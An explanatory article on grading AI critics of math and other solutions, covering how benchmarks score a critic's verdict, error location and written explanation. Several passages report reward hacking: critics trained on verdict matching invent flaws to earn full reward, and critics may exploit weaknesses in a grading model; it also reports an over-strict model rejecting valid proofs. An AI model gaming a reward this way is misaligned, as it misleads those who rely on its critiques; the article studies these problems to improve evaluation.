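# Grading a critic's explanation of an error, beyond where the error is

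## What it means to flag the right step for the wrong reason

In research on large language models, a critic is a model that reads a worked solution or proof, usually written by another model, and reports the errors in it. Developers use critics to identify what a solver should revise and to supply the reward for training new models. Researchers test critics on benchmarks of flawed solutions in which people have already marked the mistakes.

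Many of these benchmarks score a critic on whether it names the right step. A critic can pass that test and still explain the error incorrectly. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some are content with the step label, while others compare the critic's explanation with one an expert wrote beforehand, have a second model audit it, or look at what happens when someone acts on it.

### Verdict, location, explanation

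A critic has three tasks, each of which depends on the one before. The verdict is its judgment of whether the solution is right or wrong. The location is the step it names as wrong, usually the first wrong step. The error explanation is its free-text account of what is wrong at that step and why (some papers call this the "error reason" or the "rationale"). A critic that accepts a flawed solution has no location to give, and a critic that picks the wrong step explains something other than the error in question.

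*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of grade-school word problems, asks the critic for a verdict, a location and an explanation in one reply. The critic goes through the solution step by step, then writes "correct" or "wrong" on one line, a step number or "N/A" on another, and its analysis of the first error on the last. The prompt in *DeepCritic* (2025) also has the critic comment on every step, but the final answer is a single boxed number, which is the index of the earliest wrong step, or -1 if there is none. That number gives both the verdict and the location, and a program can read it without looking at the comments.

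Two rates summarize how well a critic's verdicts match the labels. The true positive rate is the share of valid solutions that the critic accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid solutions that it rejects. Neither means much alone, since a critic that accepts everything gets 100% on the first and zero on the second. Papers also define the TNR differently. The plain version counts any rejection of an invalid solution, while *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) counts a rejection only if the critic also picks the right step.

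The location of an error can also be labelled, though the label is slightly less definite. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes many cases where either of two neighbouring steps could equally be considered the wrong one. In one remainder problem, the solver misidentifies a pattern in step 3 and applies it in step 4, so a reasonable person could mark either. The paper therefore accepts an answer that is one step off in either direction.

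No such comparison works for the explanation. Two people can describe the same error in almost entirely different words, and changing one word can reverse a claim. A person or a model, called the grader, has to read the explanation and judge it.

### The gift-bag problem

A case study in *MR-GSM8K* shows how a critic can fail the third task while succeeding at the first two. In the problem, Christina is planning a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't turn up. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. She needs 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags, so she will spend $24.

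The solution under review is a short program:

1. Set the no-show rate to 1/4.
2. Set the number of invited guests to 16.
3. Multiply the guests by 0.75 to get the bags needed, which gives 12.
4. Add the no-show rate to the bags needed, which gives 12.25.
5. Multiply by $2, which gives $24.50.
6. Print the result.

The error is clearly in step 4. Steps 5 and 6 also contain a wrong number, but only because they inherit it from step 4. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) labels each step a critic flags according to whether it contains a new error, propagates an earlier one, merely restates a wrong result, or is actually correct. By these labels, step 4 contains the new error, step 5 propagates it, and step 6 restates it.

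Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly judged the solution wrong and correctly named step 4. It said the student had added the no-show fraction to the bags "instead of subtracting it from the invited_guests" and only then multiplying by 0.75.

Taken literally, that repair subtracts 1/4 from 16 guests, which leaves 15.75 guests. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 11.8125 bags and a bill of about $23.63. A charitable reader will assume that Claude meant a quarter *of the guests*, which leaves 12 guests and gives 12 × 0.75 = 9 bags, or $18. But the figure of 0.75 bags per guest already accounts for the quarter of the guests who stay away, so this version counts the no-shows twice. The correct fix is to delete step 4 and buy the 12 bags calculated in step 3.

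Read charitably, Claude's correction is still much worse than the original mistake. The student's program overspends by 50 cents, while following Claude's advice leaves Christina three bags short. Zeng and colleagues comment that the model managed to "hallucinate on the error reason" and that its correction contains another unit error. Subtracting a fraction from a headcount is indeed the same kind of mistake as adding one to a number of bags.

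Still, the explanation is partly true. The student did wrongly add 1/4 to the number of bags, and Claude's reply mentions this first. A hurried grader could stop reading there and pass the explanation. On a benchmark that scores only the location, the explanation would not affect the score.

### How explanations go wrong

The gift-bag explanation identifies the flaw but misstates its cause. Explanations can fail in at least three other ways, which graders need to handle differently.

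A critic can name a flaw that is not there. In another *MR-GSM8K* case, a basketball coach spends $112, a baseball coach buys x balls at $3 each, and the difference is $85. The solution sets up 112 − 3x = 85 and correctly gets x = 9. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rejected it at that equation, saying the student should have written 3x = 112 − 85, which is the same equation rearranged. Checking the verdict against the label catches this mistake because the solution was right. On a flawed solution, a critic could invent a flaw and still match the label. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, encountered this problem when they trained a critic for mathematical proofs by rewarding it for matching experts' scores. They point out that such a critic can get the full reward on a bad proof by predicting the right score and making up the problems.

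A critic can also flag a flaw that is real but harmless. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a flawed proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves with a given area. In step 5, the proof defines a normal vector pointing to the right of the curve, then uses a curvature formula meant for the left-pointing one. This flips a sign, but the argument needs only that the curvature is constant, which a flipped sign doesn't change. The proof fails in step 9, where it treats the circle as the minimum because it is the only stationary curve, without showing that a minimum exists. A critic that rejects the proof over the sign convention reaches the right verdict and makes a true complaint, but misses why the proof fails.

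It might even get credit for the location, since step 5 would be the recorded answer if annotators had marked only the first error of any size. Kong and colleagues give this as their reason for having experts read the whole proof and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. Strong critics often make the opposite mistake of treating harmless things as fatal. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in their data, and they attributed 94 of those rejections to over-strictness, such as objecting to a routine omission.

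Some explanations are too vague to be wrong. Claude's reply on the gift bags ended by attributing the error to a misunderstanding of how to account for the no-shows. That is true, but it would be true of almost any mistake a student could make on this problem. If Claude had written only that sentence, a grader looking for false statements would have found none. In *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), an author read 25 model-written critiques by hand to see why they helped so little. Six were generic and said nothing specific to the table under review, five seemed right at first but proved unsound on closer reading, and five contained plain factual errors. The sample is tiny and the task is far from mathematics, but the result suggests that a grader who looks only for falsehoods will miss many of the useless critiques.

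Explanations like Claude's are half right. Shao and colleagues have the grader judge separately whether the defect exists and whether the critic's analysis of it is accurate. For the gift bags, the defect exists but the analysis is inaccurate. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws in the questions people ask them, uses a three-point scale instead. A diagnosis scores 2 if it pinpoints the core error, 1 if it is relevant but misses the root cause or strays from it, and 0 if it is unrelated to the actual defect. Claude's explanation would probably get a 1. If the only choices were "right" and "wrong", two careful graders could easily grade it differently.

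### Why the reason matters

A person or model repairing a six-line program may need only the location of the error. To repair a long proof, they also need to know what to change, and the evidence suggests that knowing something is wrong does not help a solver much. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that when models correctly flagged a wrong answer and then produced their own replacement, the replacement was also wrong in 53 to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

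Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after individual critiques. In one condition, a model reviewed its own answers to 100 olympiad problems and had one chance to revise each answer it rejected. It rejected 59 answers, 18 of which were correct. In 15 of those 18 cases, the solver ignored the critique and kept its answer. In the other three, it followed the critique and ended up with a wrong answer. Of the 41 rejected answers that were wrong, the solver corrected nine, changed 23 to a different wrong answer, and left nine unchanged. This is a small pilot, and Tanveer scored only final answers, so it's unclear how many of the 23 failures came from a bad explanation and how many from poor revision.

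*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, from video captioning. Trained experts wrote critiques of machine-written captions, and the team used these critiques to train a model. They then deliberately spoiled the critiques and trained again. With the good critiques, the model could tell a corrected caption from the faulty original 89.8% of the time. This fell to 67.2% when the critiques noted the errors but left out the fix, and to 47.1%, slightly worse than chance, when they contained a false correction. Critiques that only pointed out an error therefore did less damage than critiques that also gave a wrong correction. It is a guess that the same holds for mathematics, but the gift-bag case fits the pattern.

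The explanation also matters to whoever is deciding whether to trust the critic. Often they cannot solve the problem themselves, so the explanation is the only evidence they can inspect. If it is false, the critic may have found the right step by luck or from a vague sense that something looked odd, and neither is much reason to rely on the critic next time. The same problem occurs outside mathematics. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examines models that judge whether software contains a security vulnerability, and its title refers to cases where the judgment is right but the argument for it is flawed.

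### Graders and references

A grader can accept a wrong explanation, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false fail. The most important figure for this subject is the wrong-reason share, the fraction of correctly located errors whose explanation the grader judges wrong. If a critic correctly locates 100 errors and the grader rejects 20 of the explanations, the share is 20%. A lenient grader's false passes make the share too low, and a pedantic grader's false fails make it too high.

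Researchers often give the grader a reference explanation, which is a description of the error that they know to be correct. Usually an expert has written it in advance. One example from the *MR-GSM8K* manual, paraphrased, is that Raymond is six years older than Samantha, who is 31, so he must be 37, not 25, and the model misunderstood the age difference. Researchers can also get a reference by planting the error themselves. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* inserts known mistakes into sound arguments because its field had no labels for reasoning errors.

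A model that grades critiques is called a meta-verifier, whether or not it has a reference. Using one risks circularity, because people test critics out of doubt that models can diagnose errors, and the meta-verifier needs that same skill to judge whether a diagnosis is correct. A human grader who finds the mathematics hard has much the same problem. A written reference might solve it by letting the grader compare two explanations instead of diagnosing the error. *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which extends the three tasks to seven subjects from medicine to coding, explicitly assumes that although finding and explaining the error is hard for GPT-4, checking an explanation against the expert's should be easier.

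## The view that the location label is enough

The simplest way to avoid an unreliable grader is to score only where the critic locates the error. If annotators agree in advance on which step is wrong, a program can compare the critic's step number with theirs, and nobody has to judge the critic's explanation.

### Scoring by step number

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built on this idea. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level. As in *DeepCritic*, the critic answers with a single number, either the number of the step with the error (counting from zero) or -1 if there is no error.

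One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution under review correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°. Step 2 then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), but the two have opposite signs, so the error leads towards 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. The label is step 2, and any critic that answers 2 gets the point, whatever its explanation.

The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must name the exact step, and its accuracy on correct ones, where it must answer -1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a critic that never flags anything scores zero.

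Zheng and colleagues defend this format because it is simple and so suits many types of model. Some of these, such as process reward models, only score each step and write no explanation. The one in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) estimates the probability that the reasoning is still valid at each step, and its answer on ProcessBench is the first step where that estimate is below 0.5. A benchmark that graded explanations would have to leave such models out. Zheng and colleagues count the ability to explain errors as an advantage of ordinary language models, and they do not argue that explanations are unimportant.

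*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the format to science and logic, with 3,595 solutions in nine subjects. Its annotators also recorded the type and cause of each error, but models only have to give the step number. Finding the step is hard enough to separate current models. With extended thinking switched off, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.4 on ProcessBench but averaged 63.8 on LSR-Ben, and GPT-5.5 fell from 72.7 to 50.1.

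The best argument for scoring only the location is that it eliminates grader error. A grader that reads explanations produces false passes and false fails, and the pattern of these errors changes whenever someone replaces the grading model. Comparing two step numbers gives every laboratory the same result. It's also fairly hard to pass by accident, because solutions in LSR-Ben average 13.7 steps. A critic that regularly picks the right step has probably detected something about what is wrong there, although a lucky guess is always possible.

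People may also find it easier to agree on where an error is than on what kind of error it is. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that take dozens of actions to complete a task. Two human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and their agreement on the step had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two language models then sorted the mistakes into 88 detailed categories, with a kappa of only 0.30. The judges and tasks were different, so the gap is only suggestive, but anyone who grades explanations has to expect some of the same disagreement.

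### The label as a training reward

A score a program can compute is also convenient for training, which may need thousands of scores an hour. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual objective for a process reward model as maximizing the probability of the labelled position of the first error.

Rahman and colleagues give the strongest example of what such labels can do. They trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to judge every step of an agent's run. In the last stage of training, which used reinforcement learning, Scout wrote its own analyses and was rewarded when its judgments matched the human labels, but not for the quality of its reasoning.

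On failed runs, Rahman and colleagues base 70% of the reward on the product of two rates, the share of correct steps the critic calls correct and the share of wrong steps it calls wrong. The other 30% is for a correct verdict on the whole run. They multiply the rates because averaging them would reward a critic that finds nothing. If a failed run has 18 correct steps and two wrong ones, a critic that calls every step correct would get 0.5 from the average but gets zero from the product. Without the reward for the verdict, a critic that had not yet caught a single mistake would get no signal to learn from.

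Scout located first mistakes better than much larger models. The best of six leading models found the exact step in only 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Picking the one of an agent's attempts at a task that Scout rated highest also raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs.

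This is good evidence that location labels can train a useful critic, but weaker evidence that explanations don't matter. Before the reinforcement learning, Scout learned to imitate analyses written by another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which had seen the correct labels. Rahman and colleagues kept an analysis only if its step-by-step judgments matched those labels, and they did not separately check its reasons. So Scout did learn from explanations, but not from graded ones. When it chose between attempts, it ranked them by how likely each was to be correct, so the higher success rates don't show whether Scout knew where or why the losing attempts went wrong.

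### A box or a sentence

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward directly. Its critics decide whether an image matches a written prompt. If it doesn't, the critic must also identify the fault, either by drawing a box around the faulty region or by explaining the fault in words.

They trained two vision-language models, OmniVerifier-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, once with each kind of answer. Each version earned a reward for a correct verdict, but on a mismatched image its box or explanation also had to be right. A program scored the box by dividing the area it shared with a reference box by the total area the two covered, and counted anything above 0.6 as correct. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, checked whether the critic's explanation meant the same thing as a reference explanation.

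Zhang and colleagues trained the critics for 80 steps, then tested them on ViVerBench, a benchmark of verdicts about images. They also tried a third reward, which the critic earned by placing a single point inside the reference box.

| Reward for the diagnosis | OmniVerifier-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| Box | 0.661 | 0.671 |
| Text explanation | 0.662 | 0.670 |
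| Point | 0.662 | 0.671 |

Boxes and text tie on accuracy, so the paper's headline finding that boxes "beat" text holds only for speed and memory. Scoring a box took 0.021 milliseconds, while scoring a text explanation took 20.2, almost a thousand times longer. Most of a training step goes on other work, so using boxes made each step only about a fifth shorter, down from 10.27 minutes to 8.13 for OmniVerifier-7B and from 11.08 to 8.74 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Boxes also needed less memory because there was no second model to run.

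Zhang and colleagues' other argument concerns reward hacking, where a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task. A critic produces many explanations during training, and some will happen to exploit a weakness in the grading model, which might pass anything long and confident or anything that mentions the right object. Training reinforces whatever passes. With a box, there is no wording to exploit. The worry is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show reward hacking happening. The critics trained on text did just as well as the others, so if they were exploiting weaknesses in Qwen3-4B, this didn't visibly harm their verdicts in 80 steps.

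The larger problem is that a box marks where the fault is without explaining it. A box around a dog could mean that the dog is the wrong colour, is in the wrong place or shouldn't be there at all. ViVerBench measures verdicts, so the tie shows that the two rewards were equally good at teaching critics to accept or reject images, but not that the box-trained critics could explain what they had found.

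Another result in the same paper suggests that verdict scores are a poor guide to diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues later trained the verdict and the box as separate tasks. On real photographs that did not match their prompts, OmniVerifier-7B's rate of locating the error rose from 49.5% to 67.0%, but its ViVerBench score rose only from 0.661 to 0.668. A large difference in explaining errors could easily go unnoticed in the verdict score too.

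### Rewarding the rationale in proofs

A training experiment on mathematical proofs suggests the opposite. Kong and colleagues trained two versions of Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, as critics. They rewarded one for its verdict alone. For the other, the reward also depended on a grading model's comparison of the critic's full analysis with an expert's. They tested both on 94 proofs not used in training and scored only the verdicts.

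The untrained model rejected 51.6% of the invalid proofs. Rewarding the verdict raised this true negative rate to 67.3%, and rewarding the rationale as well raised it to 72.1%. The critic trained on both also accepted slightly more of the valid proofs, 66.1% compared with 65.5% for the version trained on verdicts alone. Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, rose from 66.4 to 69.0.

So a reward for good reasons seems to improve verdicts too, plausibly because a critic trained on verdicts alone can earn reward while inventing flaws, the problem Shao and colleagues ran into, and this habit leads to wrong verdicts on other proofs. The effect is modest. The test had 94 proofs, some of them valid, so a gain of 4.8 points in the true negative rate amounts to fewer than five proofs.

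The two experiments made different comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other, even though explanations appeared to add something for proofs and nothing for images. Zhang and colleagues compared a location with an explanation, and did not train a third critic for the same 80 steps on the verdict alone. Kong and colleagues compared a verdict with a full analysis, and their grader gave credit for finding the right errors as well as for explaining them, so some or all of their gain could have come from the location. Both results are compatible with the view that a critic should have to say something more specific than "wrong", and that a location is specific enough.

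There are also reasons to expect a real difference between the two fields. Zhang and colleagues made their mismatched examples automatically, by changing a detail in the prompt or erasing an object from the picture. When a fault is this simple, a critic that can point to the right spot has probably identified what is wrong there. A step in a proof may contain several claims, and the flaw may be something the step leaves out, so the step number leaves much more to explain.

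The quality of the grading may also matter. Qwen3-4B gave a yes or no, while Kong and colleagues used a much larger model that scored each analysis on four levels. A cruder grader gives a noisier reward, which could have hidden some of the benefit of text in the image experiment. Neither paper ran the experiment needed to settle the question, which is to train some critics of proofs on the location alone and others on the location plus the explanation, then grade both groups on their explanations.

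### Which step is the error?

All of this assumes that the location label is right. Critics of location scoring can reply that locating an error takes judgment, and there is a good deal of evidence for this in the annotation records.

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training and gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution at first, and up to two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. The first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the olympiad-level Omni-MATH solutions that were kept and labelled as flawed. Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the remaining labels may be wrong, especially on the hardest problems.

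Physicists also had trouble agreeing on where an error was. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 model-written solutions to difficult physics questions. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised this to 64%. In the main study, human experts and a pair of debating language models labelled the solutions independently. When both marked a step as wrong, they marked the same one 51.4% of the time. That is far above the 15.1% expected by chance, but low for a method that relies on exact comparison.

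Some of this disagreement is about what "the error" means. A mistake can look reasonable when it first appears and become obvious only through its consequences. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chain of medical reasoning about a 10-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 commits to a cause without enough support. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genes and immune cells and seem fine. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is absurd, because beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. Step 2 is labeled as the error, but an existing method that checks each part against what came before picked step 5.

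Wang and colleagues treat this as a failure to find the source, and their own method does find it. The method checks whether each step can support the next, then tries repairing the suspect steps to see which repair removes the inconsistency. On medical reasoning with Qwen2.5-32B, it located 40.0% of the errors, against 27.6% for the older method, but it accepted fewer of the correct solutions. Still, location scoring gives full marks to a critic that names step 2 for a bad reason, and none to a critic that names step 5 and correctly and usefully points out that beta cells do not make furosemide.

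The first error may also be harmless. Zheng and colleagues score the earliest error because it is hard to judge whether later steps that build on it are correct. This justifies ignoring errors that follow from the first, but it doesn't make the first error the important one. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions that reached the correct answer despite a false step. In 22 of them, the error did not undermine the answer because the solver repaired or abandoned it, the error concerned a side remark, or the answer was not sensitive to it. Yeadon and colleagues still chose to label the first false step, because deciding which step was most responsible for the result would have required a second, less reliable judgment.

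Kong and colleagues had experts make that harder judgment by separating fatal errors from recoverable ones, as in the proof about the circle. A benchmark could score critics on the first fatal step alone, so this objection calls for better location labels, not necessarily graded explanations. But some failures have no single location. Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43% of failed agent runs, because the problems built up gradually.

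Disputed labels also make a critic's mistakes hard to interpret. On the flawed solutions in LSR-Ben, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the labelled one 41.7% of the time. It may have invented those errors, caught real mistakes that the annotators missed, or objected to something trivial, as it often did with Kong and colleagues' proofs. The step number doesn't show which of these happened, so someone would have to read what GPT-5.5 wrote.

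When the annotators of LSR-Ben disagreed about a step, Sun and colleagues showed each of them the others' labels and the causes they had written down, and asked them to accept the other view or argue against it. If two rounds of this did not produce a majority, they dropped the solution. The annotators needed explanations to decide where the error was, even though the benchmark does not ask critics for any.

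## The view that explanations should be matched to a written reference

An annotator who marks a step as wrong usually has a reason and can write it down. A grader can then check whether the critic's explanation matches that reason. Scoring only the error's location doesn't require a grader, but here the grader has a reference answer to compare against.

Zeng and colleagues built MR-GSM8K on this idea in 2023, and a second team with the same lead author extended it to other subjects in 2024 with MR-Ben. Later work applies the method to university-level proofs, with more elaborate references and matching rules.

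### Writing the reference

MR-GSM8K contains 2,999 solutions to grade-school math problems, 1,571 of them flawed. MetaMath-7B, a small math model, wrote all the solutions, and the team aimed for about half to reach the right answer. Some problems, like the gift-bag one, ask for a short program. Others give the final answer and ask for one of the original quantities, like the problem about the baseball coach.

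Zeng and colleagues had candidate annotators read a manual, watch a demonstration video and label a small trial set, then recruited those who did well. The annotators counted any solution with a wrong final answer as wrong. If the answer was right, they still had to check whether the reasoning was sound. In wrong solutions, they recorded the first step that left the path to the correct solution, ignoring merely redundant steps, and explained the error.

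Annotators had to write each reference explanation as if explaining the error to another person, describing what the solver did, identifying the misunderstanding behind it and giving the correct result. They also had to mention "all possible viewpoints", because a critic might describe the same error from a different angle. The reference was meant to let someone else compare it with a critic's explanation and quickly tell whether the critic was right.

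The gift-bag problem shows why these requirements matter. A critic could correctly object that step 4 adds a fraction of the guests to a number of bags, which have different units, or that it allows for the no-shows a second time after step 3. If the reference mentioned only the units, a critic that pointed out the double counting might fail despite being right. If the reference left out the correct figure of 12 bags, a grader would have nothing to check Claude's faulty repair against.

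Not every reference meets this standard. In one published example, Chester eats three eggs a day for 30 days, then five a day for the next 30, and the question is how many dozen eggs he needs. The program under review first sets the number of months of eating three eggs a day to 2. The reference explanation is that this value is unsupported, because Chester eats three eggs a day for only 30 days. That is correct, but it doesn't identify the misunderstanding. The solver may have thought Chester ate three eggs a day for all 60 days, or two months. If a critic offered that diagnosis, the grader would have to judge whether it was plausible without help from the reference.

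Two annotators labelled each solution, and one of four supervisors reviewed their disagreements, particularly those about the verdict or the step. A random half of the solutions then had another check, which also covered the explanations, and Zeng and colleagues inspected about a tenth themselves. The explanations therefore seem to have had less scrutiny than the step numbers, probably because a disagreement between two paragraphs is harder to spot than one between two numbers.

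MR-Ben is about twice the size, with 5,975 solutions in mathematics, medicine, biology, physics, chemistry, logic and coding. Logic is the largest subject, with 1,441 solutions, and coding is the smallest, with 238. Three general-purpose models of the time (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium) wrote the solutions, and about 60% of them are flawed. Some of the questions are at professional level, so Zeng and colleagues hired an annotation company whose annotators all had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a test in their subject.

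Two annotators again labelled each solution, and a quality controller settled any disagreement about the verdict or the step. Other annotators then checked that the labels were consistent across solutions to the same problem. Finally, four senior controllers reviewed a random 10% of the problems.

Annotators now wrote the correction as well as the reason in each reference, and Zeng and colleagues collected explanations from several annotators who had agreed on the verdict and the step. MR-GSM8K had relied on each writer to think of every viewpoint. Asking several people probably covers the viewpoints better, since it's hard to imagine descriptions you wouldn't use yourself.

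### Comparing instead of diagnosing

In both benchmarks, a program first compares the critic's verdict and step number with the labels. The explanation gets a grade only if both are right. This saves work and ensures that the explanation and the reference are about the same step. But it is harsh on a critic that describes the error accurately and assigns it to the next step. Experts often disagree about the exact step, so the rule must exclude some good explanations.

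Zeng and colleagues graded explanations by hand for seven critics on MR-GSM8K, but manual grading takes a long time. They estimated that testing 23 models on MR-Ben could produce 138,000 items to check, and a single item in coding or chemistry can take a person more than ten minutes. Both benchmarks therefore use GPT-4-Turbo as the grader. For MR-Ben, it receives the question, the solution, the location of the error, and the annotators' reasons and corrections, then judges whether the critic's explanation is correct.

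The approach assumes that comparing two explanations is easier than finding the error. Zeng and colleagues argue that the grader is already told where the solution goes wrong, so it only has to check whether the critic's reason agrees with the annotator's. If the reference gives the answer as 12 bags, for instance, a grader can see that a repair leading to nine bags is wrong without working out how no-shows should affect the order.

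This is plausible for a grade-school problem with a definite numerical answer. It is less obvious for an abstract argument, where telling whether two differently worded accounts describe the same mistake may take much of the knowledge needed to find the mistake.

### Turning matches into a score

Both benchmarks combine the three tasks into a single figure called the MR-Score. The verdict contributes through the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well a set of yes-or-no judgments matches the labels:

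MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of valid solutions the critic accepts, and TN is the number of flawed ones it rejects. FP is the number of flawed solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of valid ones it rejects. The MCC ranges from −1 for total disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Zeng and colleagues chose it because some mathematical models accepted or rejected almost everything. Averaging the true positive and true negative rates would give such a critic about 50%, while its MCC is close to zero.

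The other two parts are simple proportions of the flawed solutions:

Step accuracy = flawed solutions with the right verdict and step / all flawed solutions

Reason accuracy = flawed solutions with the right verdict, step and explanation / all flawed solutions

Both have the same denominator, so reason accuracy can never exceed step accuracy, and the gap between them reflects the explanations that the grader rejected. Zeng and colleagues give the weights for combining the parts as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

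MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × step accuracy + 0.5 × reason accuracy

The max() replaces a negative correlation with zero, so a critic whose verdicts are worse than chance loses nothing further.

GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the critics tested on MR-GSM8K. Without any worked examples in its prompt, it accepted 69.5% of the 1,428 valid solutions, or about 992, and rejected 91.8% of the 1,571 flawed ones, or about 1,442. That leaves about 436 valid solutions it wrongly rejected and 129 flawed ones it wrongly accepted, which gives an MCC of roughly 0.63. On a scale of 100, Zeng and colleagues report 63.3 for the MCC, 48.8 for step accuracy and 46.3 for reason accuracy. The score is therefore:

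0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3 = 12.66 + 14.64 + 23.15 = 50.45

The published figure is 50.5.

A critic with perfect verdicts and locations but no acceptable explanations would also score 50. Half of the maximum score therefore depends on the grader's judgment of the explanations, which is a strong commitment to the view that explanations matter.

The case for these exact weights is weaker. For MR-GSM8K, Zeng and colleagues tried weights in steps of 0.1 and kept those that best separated the models. For MR-Ben, Zeng and colleagues found that several combinations did this equally well, and deliberately chose one that favoured the harder tasks. Weights chosen this way help rank models, but they don't measure how much a good explanation is worth to someone who has to fix the error.

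Zeng and colleagues also argue that the exact weights matter little, because models rank in a fairly stable order on all three parts. If that were always true, it would be a reason to drop the explanations, since scoring location alone would produce the same ranking with less work. But MR-Ben's own averages include exceptions. DeepSeek-Coder-7B located more errors than Llama 3 70B (20.1% compared with 16.9%) but correctly explained fewer than half as many (5.4% compared with 12.7%).

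### References for whole proofs

An error in a grade-school solution can usually be described in a sentence or two, but the reference for a flawed proof may have to cover several errors. Kong and colleagues collected such references in VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests critics. It contains 888 model-written proofs of problems from sources such as undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams and textbooks.

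Kong and colleagues looked for proofs that were hard to judge by having an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each one several times. They discarded proofs on which its verdict was clear and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. The benchmark therefore concentrates on mistakes that are easy to miss, which also makes the references hard to write.

Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training read each proof in full. They wrote a comment on what was right and wrong with it, and recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. A fatal error, such as proving only one direction of an "if and only if" statement, stops the proof from establishing its conclusion. A recoverable error, such as a slip in notation or a small missing justification, needs only a local repair. Experts flagged doubtful cases for discussion. They did not have to record errors after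 the first fatal one, since the proof had already failed.

The experts also saw critiques written by models, including guesses about where the first error was. Kong and colleagues told them to rely on their own judgment and not trust these critiques by default. But someone who has just read a fluent account of one error may still describe it in similar terms or be slower to notice another. These references may therefore be less independent of models than one would expect from the phrase "expert annotation".

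The grader also treats a proof as correct only if the expert recorded no errors of either type. A proof whose only fault is a notation slip therefore counts as incorrect, even though Kong and colleagues say that recoverable errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof. A critic that sensibly overlooked the slip and accepted the proof would get no credit. This is a strange incentive, because GPT-5.5 already rejects many valid proofs on this benchmark by being too strict.

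### What counts as a match

The grader is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It receives the problem, the proof, the critic's analysis and the expert's annotation, along with instructions to treat the annotation as the truth and not to judge the proof again. An issue raised by the critic matches the expert's only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It points to a step that the expert marked as wrong.
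2. Its reason agrees in substance with the expert's comment.
3. The text of the proof supports it.

The last condition catches critics that misquote a proof and then refute the misquotation. The critic's wording may differ from the expert's, and the critic doesn't have to call the error fatal. But if the critic names the right step and gives a materially wrong reason, the grader counts the expert's error as missed and the critic's claim as a false alarm.

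The grader then gives the whole analysis one of four levels. In the proof about the circle, the fatal error is the missing existence argument in step 9, and the recoverable one is the sign error in step 5. Applying the rules to some possible critiques of that proof gives these scores, assuming that the critic raises no other false alarms:

| The critic's analysis | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the missing existence argument and the sign error | Exact match | 1 |
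| Finds only the missing existence argument | Basic match | 0.75 |
| Rejects the proof over the sign error alone | Poor match | 0.5 |
| Rejects step 9 for an unrelated reason | Poor match | 0.5 |
| Accepts the proof | Wrong verdict | 0 |

A grade is more informative than a yes or no because it distinguishes a critic that finds the decisive flaw from one that makes a true but trivial complaint. False alarms also lower the grade, so a critic can't get full marks by listing every possible objection and letting the grader pick out the correct one.

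But the scale is lenient on bad explanations. A critic that rejected every invalid proof for invented reasons would still average 0.5 on those proofs. Kong and colleagues used the same scores as rewards when they trained their own critic, so it still received half the reward when it invented a flaw in an invalid proof.

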